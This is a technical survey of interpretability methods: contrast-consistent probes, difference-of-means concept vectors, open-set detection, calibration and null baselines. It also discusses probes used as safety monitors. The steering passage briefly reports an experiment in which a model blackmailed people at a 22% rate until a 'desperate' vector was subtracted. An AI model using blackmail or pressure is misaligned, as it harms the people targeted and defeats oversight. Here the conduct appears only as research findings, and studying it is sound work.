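### Which difference does the probe find?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions can bring both losses to zero, just as truth can. For example, let $p^+$ be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and let $p^-$ be the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both losses are zero.

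The proof shows that such a probe could exist, but a linear probe might be unable to express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews, made contrast pairs about whether each review was positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many learned to identify the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion from someone called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

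The best-match problem arises here too, with every direction in activation space as a candidate. The search returns the direction with the lowest loss even if the model has no representation of truth. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) similarly notes that unsupervised probes assume the desired feature is the most salient difference within the pairs, not merely that it exists.

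Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a partial remedy. "Banana" distracts the probe even though it appears in both texts of a pair. Their explanation is that models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana", so the difference between the two activations depends on the extra word. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which cancels what distinguishes the texts, including truth, and leaves what they share. They then grouped similar pairs into clusters and subtracted the averages within each cluster instead of over the whole dataset.

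On Mistral-7B, a small open model, this raised accuracy on reviews with random words from 53% to 77%. A simpler method, which takes the direction along which the pairs' differences vary most, improved from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce one of Farquhar and colleagues' results, in which the prompt only hinted at Alice's opinion. The original method worked well on three other models. So, at least in some models, the distractions may have to be fairly blatant to cause problems. But Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy can't separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as believing.

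More recent work has changed the explanation of why contrast-consistent search works. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with one loss at a time on five datasets where the full method did well. Accuracy was 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss, which gives the method its name.

A direction can have a low consistency loss without separating the two texts of a pair. If one direction gives the texts logits of 0.02 and 0.01, and another gives them 3 and −2.5, the probabilities are about 0.505 and 0.503 for the first direction and about 0.95 and 0.08 for the second. The first has the lower consistency loss, even though it hardly responds to anything and puts both texts on the same side. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations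 vary a lot. This helps when the intended contrast is prominent, but presumably leads the probe to the wrong feature when a different one is prominent.

They propose comparing a direction's inconsistency with how much the activations vary along it. This makes the search a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. On one dataset, the old method's accuracy averaged 71% over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

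The solution also includes eigenvalues, which indicate how strongly each direction separates the pairs. On the datasets where the old method was unreliable, no single contrast stood out, so the eigenvalues provide some warning when the search has found nothing clear. They don't identify the contrast when one does stand out. In Farquhar and colleagues' data, for example, the strongest contrast would be the one between bananas and sheds.

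Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) nonetheless used the method to assess whether models are safe, in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, added "Yes" or "No" to each, and checked whether the four scores were consistent. One of their measures is close to zero if the probe separates the statements perfectly, but also if it outputs 0.5 for everything. They therefore added a second measure, which estimates how often the probe accepts or rejects both statements. It is 0 for perfect separation and 0.5 if the probe always outputs 0.5.

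Some of the pairs Sadiekh and colleagues use are not strict opposites. One contrasts the claim that women are too emotional to lead with the claim that women are effective leaders in many fields, and in other pairs of this kind both claims might well be false. They warn that their scores reflect relative activation magnitudes and aren't probabilities in the usual sense. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that this method, which needs no labels, still needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

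### The missing zero point

For many concepts, researchers skip the search and simply subtract the average activation of the negative examples, $\mu_-$, from that of the positive ones, $\mu_+$. This difference of means has a direction and a length, but no point at which the concept begins. Adding any vector $c$ to every activation leaves it unchanged:

$$(\mu_+ + c) - (\mu_- + c) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

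Adding the same amount to every activation leaves the vector unchanged but shifts every score equally. Suppose again that activations have one dimension, and that desperate stories average 12 and calm stories 8. The vector is 4, so the averages score 48 and 32, and even a typical calm story scores well above zero for desperation. If the averages were 2 and −2, the vector would still be 4, but the scores would be 8 and −8. Because the vector is the same in both cases, a score of zero has no special meaning.

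A user therefore has to choose a reference point, and the choice can determine the answer. In the example with stories at 12 and 8, suppose ordinary text averages 11 with a standard deviation of 1. Three reasonable-looking rules give the following results for a new text at 10.5.

| Reference point | Result for a text at 10.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | Score of 42, so desperate |
| Midpoint between the two kinds of story (10) | Above it, so desperate |
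| Average of ordinary text (11) | Half a standard deviation below it, so not desperate |

The midpoint is the usual boundary between two groups of the same shape and size. It is sensible if every text belongs to one of the groups, but some texts, such as tax forms, belong to neither. The average of ordinary text is a better reference for a monitor that will mostly run on ordinary text, although it marks the usual level of desperation, not zero desperation.

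The steps Sofroniew and colleagues took to clean their vectors may help somewhat. If neutral text varies mainly along the directions they removed, its scores should vary less. But the standard method for finding such directions first subtracts the average, so the directions describe how neutral texts differ from one another. The average neutral text can still score well above or below zero.

Steering can't establish the zero point either. Subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 0%. The model may have been somewhat desperate before the subtraction removed its desperation, or it may not have been desperate at all and the subtraction made it unusually serene. The result is consistent with both, because the experiment shows only the effect of shifting the model's activations along the vector's direction.

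Schouten and Bloem distinguish two uses of a single vector. Steering uses it to move an activation from "false" to "true", and a detector uses it to define a boundary between the two. In the ideal case, the direction to move in is perpendicular to the boundary, but it may not be when the concept overlaps with other features. Even when it is perpendicular, defining the boundary also requires a position.

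Hollowell encountered the problem of the missing baseline while trying to read the emotion vectors as words. A language model rescales its final activation before turning it into scores for words, and in Gemma 2 27B this step multiplies some dimensions by as much as 82. A difference of means lacks the ordinary variation that keeps the result stable for a real activation. When Hollowell put the vectors through the same step, the word "guilt" dropped out of the top five words for the "guilty" vector.

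## Can a system detect that the right answer is not on its list?

To detect a missing answer, a system needs a score that drops when nothing on its list fits. Most research on such scores uses image classifiers because researchers can easily test them by training a network on some classes and then showing it others.

This research goes by two names. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes open-set recognition as sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting any that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection means noticing that an input comes from a different source than the training data. Many papers treat the two as the same task. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), for example, defines out-of-distribution detection as estimating the probability that the true label is not among the training labels. But the tasks can call for different answers.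 Suppose the list is dog, wolf and fox, and the network learned from ordinary photos.

| | A label on the list is correct | No label on the list is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar kind of image | Photo of a dog | Photo of a jackal |
| Unfamiliar kind of image | Charcoal sketch of a dog | X-ray of a suitcase |

A detector of unfamiliar images would tend to accept the jackal and reject the sketch, even though "dog" is the correct label for the sketch. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that standard detectors typically can't distinguish a distorted image of a known class from an image of a new class, because both get unusual scores.

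Open-set recognition also differs from the older practice of rejecting an input when a classifier can't decide between two classes. A blurred animal that might be a dog or a wolf is ambiguous, but its label is on the list. An input can also be unambiguous and belong to no class. Mahdavi and Carvalho give the example of a linear classifier that separates bicycles from aeroplanes. It divides the whole space in two, so everything on one side counts as an aeroplane, and confidence grows with distance from the boundary. Open space risk measures this problem:

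$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier recognizes an aeroplane and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the space far from any training example, and $S$ includes both $O$ and the space around the known aeroplanes. The ratio is the share of the space labelled "aeroplane" that is far from any known aeroplane. Giving each class its own sigmoid doesn't limit the space labelled "aeroplane", because an input infinitely far from the training data can still activate a sigmoid, as Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) point out in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*.

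### Three scores from the logits

The simplest detectors apply a threshold to one of these scores:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Softmax normalization removes the overall level of the logits, so the largest softmax probability does not reflect it. Two scores that keep this level are the largest logit and the energy score, which is the log-sum-exp of the logits (some papers reverse its sign). In the earlier CLIP example, both scores are 10 points higher for the dog than for the teapot, although the softmax probabilities are equal.

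Researchers often compare detectors by setting each one's threshold so that it accepts 95% of the images whose class is on the list. They then report the share of other images it accepts, which papers call FPR@95, though "false acceptance rate" is a clearer name.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, compared seven detectors on 17 image collections, using image-text models such as CLIP. No detector was reliable everywhere, and each had a false acceptance rate above 80% on at least one collection. They explain this with two quantities. Level is an image's highest cosine with any label, and sharpness is how far that cosine exceeds the average over all the labels. If the softmax multiplier is 1, the cosines $c_k$ are so close together that

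$$\max_k p_k \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\left(\max_k c_k - \bar{c}\right), \qquad \log \sum_j e^{c_j} \approx \log K + \bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine. The softmax score therefore measures only sharpness. The energy score measures the average match with the whole list, which is not the same as the best match.

Which quantity is more useful depends on the images. On a collection of 200 bird species, the largest cosine had a false acceptance rate of 2%, compared with 23% for the softmax score. The softmax score worked better on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, because a listed object usually matches one label much better than the rest, while an unlisted object doesn't. Satellite photos and line drawings don't match any label much better than the others, even when the right one is on the list, so the softmax score was close to guessing. This may explain the conflict in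 the earlier evidence, since Miller and colleagues, who found the softmax better than the raw cosine, used ImageNet's long list of labels.

De la Jara and colleagues propose keeping both kinds of evidence. They convert the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among images known to be in the set, and use the lowest of the three, so a high level can't make up for a lack of sharpness, or the reverse. The method cut the softmax score's average false acceptance rate from 42.6% to 30.5%, without using any examples of out-of-set images.

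### Distance from the training examples

Logits can also omit information that the network has. A classifier's last layer multiplies the activation by one weight vector per class, so if the activation moves at right angles to all of those vectors, no logit changes. The Mahalanobis distance uses the activation $a$ itself:

$$s(a) = -\min_c \,(a - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation for class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix describing how much activations normally vary around those averages. For a one-dimensional activation, the score is minus the squared number of standard deviations to the nearest average, so a higher score means a more familiar activation. The score can detect an unusual activation even when it produces ordinary logits.

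A system can't detect a difference that its network never learned to represent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' activations lay almost entirely among those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

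The distance also includes directions unrelated to the missing class. When Li and colleagues used the out-of-set images to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet networks. But the best directions for one collection of images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of answer will be missing.

An early method, OpenMax, combined distances with logits. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, averaged the logits of each class's correctly classified training images. They then used the 20 largest distances from that average to estimate how unusual any given distance was. For a new image, OpenMax gives each of the ten highest-scoring classes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The weight is lower if the image's logits are unusually far from the class's average. All other classes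 keep a weight of 1. OpenMax reduces each logit $v_i$ accordingly and gives what it removes to a new "unknown" class:

$$\hat{v}_i = w_i v_i, \qquad \hat{v}_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_i (1 - w_i)\, v_i$$

The method then applies a softmax to the longer list. If the teapot's logits of 20, 18 and 17 were all halved, "unknown" would get the 27.5 taken from them and have the highest score by a wide margin. The method restores information about the whole pattern of logits. An image of a real shark also raises the scores of other sharks and whales, whereas an image engineered to make the network classify it as a shark may raise only one score.

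Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from ImageNet, 15,000 from classes that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 engineered to fool a network. It handled 3,450 more of them correctly than the best softmax threshold did. OpenMax was good at detecting the engineered images, but Bendale and Boult warned that it would probably not reject an unknown class that was a close variant of a known one.

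### An "unknown" class

A more direct approach is to add an "unknown" class and train it on examples. But its logit usually grows in the same way as the others, so far from the training data, a known class can have the steepest slope and receive nearly all the probability, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, fixed this by squaring each entry of the activation in the extra logit:

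$$z_{\text{unknown}} = w \cdot a^2 + b, \qquad \text{with every entry of } w \text{ positive}$$

Suppose the activation is a single number $a$, a known class has the logit $2a$, and the unknown class has the logit $0.1a^2 - 5$. At $a = 10$ the known class leads by 20 to 5, but at $a = 30$ the unknown class leads by 85 to 60. Rashid and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network, under a mild technical condition, "unknown" becomes the most probable class for almost any input scaled up far enough.

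They trained this class, and an ordinary "none" class for comparison, on 300,000 random images. The table gives false acceptance rates for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photos in 10 and 100 classes. The first column uses random noise multiplied by 10,000. The other two give averages over six more realistic test sets, although two of those are also noise.

| | Scaled noise, CIFAR-10 | Realistic sets, CIFAR-10 | Realistic sets, CIFAR-100 |
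| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard network | 100% | 51% | 77% |
| Distance-based density model | 0% | 38% | 66% |
| Ordinary "none" class | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| "Unknown" class with squares | 0% | 6% | 26% |

The guarantee matters for the scaled noise but makes almost no difference on the realistic sets, where the improvement over a standard network seems to come from the 300,000 examples, which both extra classes shared.

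Those examples also limit what the class can recognize. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "unknown" class. It recognized bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) measured how much a detector's results are inflated when researchers fit it to examples from the same collections they test it on. The inflation fell as they added more of the other collections to the fit, and it was still falling when they had added them all.

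Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, trained a separate detector on half of the unknown classes. Its AUROC was 0.975 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.748 for the largest logit of an ordinary classifier. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the detector reached only 0.724, compared with 0.629 for the largest logit. Even training on a large sample of the missing answers may not be enough when those answers vary a lot.

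Training on unknown examples can also make a system reject too much. In a related method, outlier exposure, the network learns to assign equal probabilities to all known classes when an image belongs to none of them. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other sources or had added distortions. In these cases, as with the charcoal sketch, the right answer is on the list.

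### Negative labels and "none of these"

A user of an image-text model can add candidates without any training, just by writing more labels. The best-known method, NegLabel, takes its extra labels from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the labels on the list. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give its score as

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c} e^{z_c} + \sum_{m} e^{\hat{z}_m}}$$

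where the $z_c$ are the logits of the listed labels and the $\hat{z}_m$ those of the negative ones. This is the total softmax probability of the original list after the user makes the list longer.

The teapot photo has logits of 20, 18 and 17 for dog, wolf and fox. Adding the negative label "teapot", with a logit of 28, would lower the score to 0.0004. If the only negative label were "tractor", with a logit of 17, the score would be 0.96 and the photo would be accepted as a dog, a wolf or a fox. So the score is still relative, and depends on whether someone included a label that fits the image better than the original ones do. Choosing the negative labels least similar to the original list also makes it less likely that they will include a similar animal such as "jackal".

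De la Jara and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters. NegLabel reduced the softmax score's false acceptance rate by 13.1 percentage points on ImageNet, but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The three datasets have very different classes, but the negative labels NegLabel picked for CIFAR-100 and MNIST had at least 89.5% in common with ImageNet's. General dictionary words presumably do little to describe what an image might show instead of a handwritten 7.

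CLIP turns each label into a vector separately, so an added "none of these" label gets the same vector whatever else is on the list. Its score measures how well the image matches those words, not whether the other labels are wrong. Some methods learn a "no" vector instead, but their results again depend on the training examples.

A language model reads the options of a multiple-choice question together, so "none of the above" can refer to the others. Replacing the correct option with that phrase tests whether the model can reject every other option, not just find the best one. A model that always chose "none of the above" would get all the altered questions right, so a fair test also needs the original questions with "none of the above" added. If the correct option is deleted instead and three wrong options remain, a softmax over their letters must give at least one of them a third or more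 of the probability.

### Near and far cases

Researchers call an out-of-set image near if it resembles the listed classes and far if it doesn't, and they usually apply these labels to whole collections. For networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, *AOE* (2026) uses iNaturalist (photos of plants and animals), Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and OpenImage-O (varied photos) as far collections. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports the following AUROCs on those collections for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

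| | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Energy score | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| OpenMax | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Restoring the overall level helps here, and OpenMax still performs well for an older method. Of the four methods, the Mahalanobis distance performs best on Textures and worst on the other two datasets.

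Detectors do much worse on near cases. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Using the largest logit as the detection score gave a false acceptance rate of 80% with ResNet-50, and still 45% with the largest network, which was trained on a vast number of internet images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from mislabeled ImageNet images. Other researchers had rechecked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 labels. Trained annotators examined each of these, using reverse image search and suggestions from AI models, and kept 655 whose true class they could name. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet had labeled an electric ray. Since all 655 came through ImageNet's selection process, a detector can't identify them by a difference in photo style.

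No combination of model and detector had a false acceptance rate below 51%. Among networks trained to classify ImageNet, the lowest rate was 64.4%, from a version of the Mahalanobis distance. For one strong network, the rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier collection of near cases. The images are unusually difficult because people had already given them wrong labels. But they are also the best match for the jackal in the first table, which is a familiar kind of photo whose label is missing.

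People also find it hard to establish that an answer is missing. The earlier reviewers had marked 474 of the images as definitely showing no ImageNet class. The new annotators confirmed only 205 of those, found a listed object in 197 and couldn't settle the other 72.

A high benchmark ranking is a weak guide to choosing a detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared many detectors on 56 networks and found that the particular pairing of network and detector accounted for more than 20% of the variation in performance. It also found that a more accurate classifier did not always make a better detector.

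### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think the failures come from what the scores measure, not just from imperfect formulas. They argue that a score based on logits indicates whether the network is unsure which listed label applies, and a distance indicates whether the activation is unusual, but neither indicates whether the input comes from outside the set.

They support this with cases where the questions have different answers. Many ImageNet photos contain several listed objects, so the network is unsure which label to choose even though more than one is correct. Scores based on this uncertainty separated these photos from out-of-set images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures caused the opposite error, because the networks were as confident about them as about listed objects even though they are not on the list.

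More training data wouldn't necessarily help. Some detectors measure uncertainty about a network's parameters, which shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited photos of dogs, wolves and foxes, that uncertainty would vanish, even though the network could still be given a photo of a jackal.

Li and colleagues extend the objection to models that estimate how probable an input is among the training data. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input $x$ comes from outside are proportional to

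$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{outside})}{p(x \mid \text{inside})}$$

and such a model supplies only the denominator. In one of their examples, inside values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outside values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 3 and −3 are equally improbable among the inside values. But 3 is about 55 times as probable under the outside curve as under the inside one, whereas −3 is about 3,000 times as probable under the inside curve. A detector that looks only at how unusual a value is would treat them alike. This is the likelihoodist's objection to testing a hypothesis without a rival, and an "outside" hypothesis is as hard to specify as any other catch-all.

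Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, largely agrees. In 19 tests with documents, text and images, a classifier trained on labeled examples of both known and unknown classes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector trained only on the known classes matched it, although some came fairly close. So the information was often present, but the detectors had no way to identify which differences mattered.

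Balachandran also found that some apparent failures come from mistakes in the tests. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office documents, well below chance, because the test counted memos as unknown. The network and the detector had both been trained on memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

These scores come with no general guarantee, but they can still be useful. An AUROC of 0.89 on far cases is a strong result, and a measure of unusualness works well enough where missing answers tend to look unusual. Li and colleagues call some of the error irreducible because even a classifier trained on both sides couldn't remove it, but that classifier was linear and read only the network's last activation. Earlier layers might contain information it missed. Yoshihashi and colleagues had already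 used this idea by training a network both to classify its input and to reconstruct it from several layers, which preserves details that classification alone would discard. Their method beat earlier open-set classifiers in most of their tests.

An input can come from a new source and still have its right answer on the list. Li and colleagues tested a language model that decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, using two collections from sources other than its training data. Filters based on the model's uncertainty scores accepted 95% to 96% of the pairs from SNLI, which consists of image captions, and 83% to 88% of those from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues count all of these as errors because the text comes from a different source. But the SNLI pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data,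 so accepting them was correct for a user who wants to know whether the right answer is on the list.

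## How can an explanation score be calibrated so that it can report absence?

A user who wants to know whether one concept, such as desperation, is present needs the probability that it is present given its score. A score is calibrated for presence if, for example, the concept is present in 30% of the cases where the score gives a probability of 30%. Those cases must include some where none of the listed concepts is present.

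Every example in an ordinary benchmark has a correct label on the list, so calibrating on one leaves out cases where no listed label is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool labels 1,000 benchmark examples, gives 400 of them a top score of about 0.9, and is right about 360 of the 400. It is well calibrated on the benchmark. If we add 1,000 cases with no correct label on the list, and 300 of them also score about 0.9, the tool is right about only 360 of the 700 cases with that score.

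| | Top score near 0.9 | Top label correct | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-set cases | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Out-of-set cases | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| All cases | 700 | 360 | 51% |

An out-of-set case can't have a correct top label, so for any score $s$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = P(\text{correct} \mid s, \text{in set}) \times P(\text{in set} \mid s)$$

Calibration on the benchmark estimates the first factor, 0.9, and treats the second as 1, but here the second is 400/700, or about 0.57. The second factor depends on how common out-of-set cases are where people use the tool, so they have to estimate it from data that resemble that use.

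Recalibrating a score can't separate cases that have the same score, such as the dog and the teapot that both got 0.84 from CLIP's softmax. Separating them requires a number that differs between them, such as the cosine. Calibration is also not enough to make a score useful. If 5% of texts are desperate, a tool that gives every text a 5% probability of desperation is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't use the scores to pick out the desperate texts.

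The direct way to calibrate a score is to collect many cases with and without the concept and measure how often it is present at each score. This is feasible for dogs in photos, but nobody can reliably label a language model's internal states as desperate or not. Researchers therefore often settle for a null baseline, which is the distribution of scores they get when they know the concept is absent or replace it with a random one. The baseline shows how often a given score or higher would occur by chance, which is different from the probability that the concept is absent.

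### Random concepts

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept such as stripes matters to an image classifier's decisions about a class such as zebras. A user collects pictures of stripes and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations they produce in the image classifier from those produced by random pictures. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along this vector would raise the logit for "zebra".

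Even a vector trained on random pictures has a TCAV score. To guard against meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues train each concept's vector about 500 times, each time against different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. The test rejects concepts with erratic scores, but a weak effect can pass it. If the scores averaged 0.515 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.001. All 500 runs use the same concept pictures, such as stripes, so they show only how much the result depends on the random pictures. That dependence can be large, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) warns that it can shift scores between runs.

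Later researchers measured the null instead of assuming it. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains vectors to separate one random set of pictures from another and uses their average score as the baseline, which is often, but not always, very close to 0.5. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that the t-test underestimates how much null scores vary. It instead uses a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels marking pictures as striped or not and computes a new vector each time.

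These nulls can rule out that any vector trained on the same number of pictures would have done as well, but not that the vector represents something that often occurs with stripes, such as high contrast. A TCAV score also describes a whole class, so even a highly significant one doesn't indicate whether a particular picture contains stripes.

### Random labels

A powerful probe can succeed by learning the task itself, even if the activations hardly represent the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize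 its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorize almost any tags. The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

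*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, although others have criticized their design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table could solve the control task without learning any parameters, by returning each word's tag from the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when probes read a randomly initialized model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing models. It also provides no examples of absence, since every word has a part of speech.

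### Untrained networks

A probe can also succeed because the property is easy to read from the input, whatever the network has learned. To test for this, researchers can run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. It recommends analysing $B$ random copies of the network and counting the number $b$ that do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

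$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 0.048, which is already below the usual limit of 0.05.

In one experiment, linear probes read from BERT, a language model, whether a film review was positive. They beat guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Layers that didn't beat them may still contain the information. A word like "awful" can leave a readable trace even after passing through random layers, so a probe on an untrained network might still detect negative reviews. Comparing against random copies tests whether training added anything, not whether the probe's output is correct.

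The choice of what to randomize also matters. In an experiment on geography, the paper kept a small model's trained word embeddings, the vectors it starts from, and randomized only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. The random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers scored clearly higher than the random ones. Comparing the trained layers with guessing would have overstated their contribution, because much of the information was already in the embeddings.

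Researchers have recently applied such nulls to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a dictionary of many thousands. A language model reads passages where a latent is active and describes the latent. Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts where else the latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained networks. The scores fell to near chance only when a word got a new random vector each time it appeared.

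The descriptions of latents in the random copies may well have been correct. Those latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and a description like "active on the word 'bank'" can be true of a latent in a random network. In the trained networks, latents in later layers were less tied to single tokens. A high description score therefore doesn't show that training created the latent, and Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract latents are.

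Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. Their baselines scored 0.87 on descriptions and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. But one of the baselines was only partly random, because its directions could move as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction that has moved that far can have a cosine of 0.6 with something unrelated to its starting point. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the study's main model, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

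One fixed-direction result that is harder to dismiss comes from testing whether a dictionary contains a concept such as positive sentiment. Researchers pick the latent that best separates examples with the concept from those without it. At one setting, a dictionary of fixed random directions and a fully trained one both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. The random dictionary had 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will match a concept by chance.

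### The best of many

Suppose the scores of random concepts follow a bell curve, and a concept scores 3.2 standard deviations above their average. A single random concept has a probability of about 0.0007 of scoring that high. If a tool tries 1,000 concepts and reports the best, however, its score should be compared with the best of 1,000 random ones. If those are independent, the probability that at least one reaches 3.2 is

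$$1 - (1 - 0.0007)^{1000} \approx 0.5$$

So a result that looks like a one-in-1,450 event has about a one-in-two chance of occurring. The last column of the table gives the score that the best random concept would exceed about 5% of the time.

| Number of candidates | Chance that the best reaches 3.2 | Score needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.07% | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 2.58 |
| 171 | 11% | 3.44 |
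| 1,000 | 50% | 3.89 |
| 73,728 | Almost 100% | 4.83 |

These thresholds use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of candidates. The correction is valid even if the candidates are related, but it may then be stricter than necessary. For example, the 171 emotion vectors overlap, so their best score behaves like the best score from a smaller set of independent vectors.

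A simulation can account for the overlap. Researchers score the whole list on many texts that contain none of the concepts, record only the highest score for each text, and compare new top scores with those. This also avoids assuming that scores follow a bell curve far out in the tail, where they may not. But 1,000 texts are too few to show that a top score would occur by chance much less often than once in 1,000 texts.

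The number of candidates should include everything researchers tried, such as different layers, even if they report only one. Someone who decided in advance to look at the desperation vector alone can use the uncorrected value of 0.0007, however many other vectors exist.

### A significance test for neuron labels

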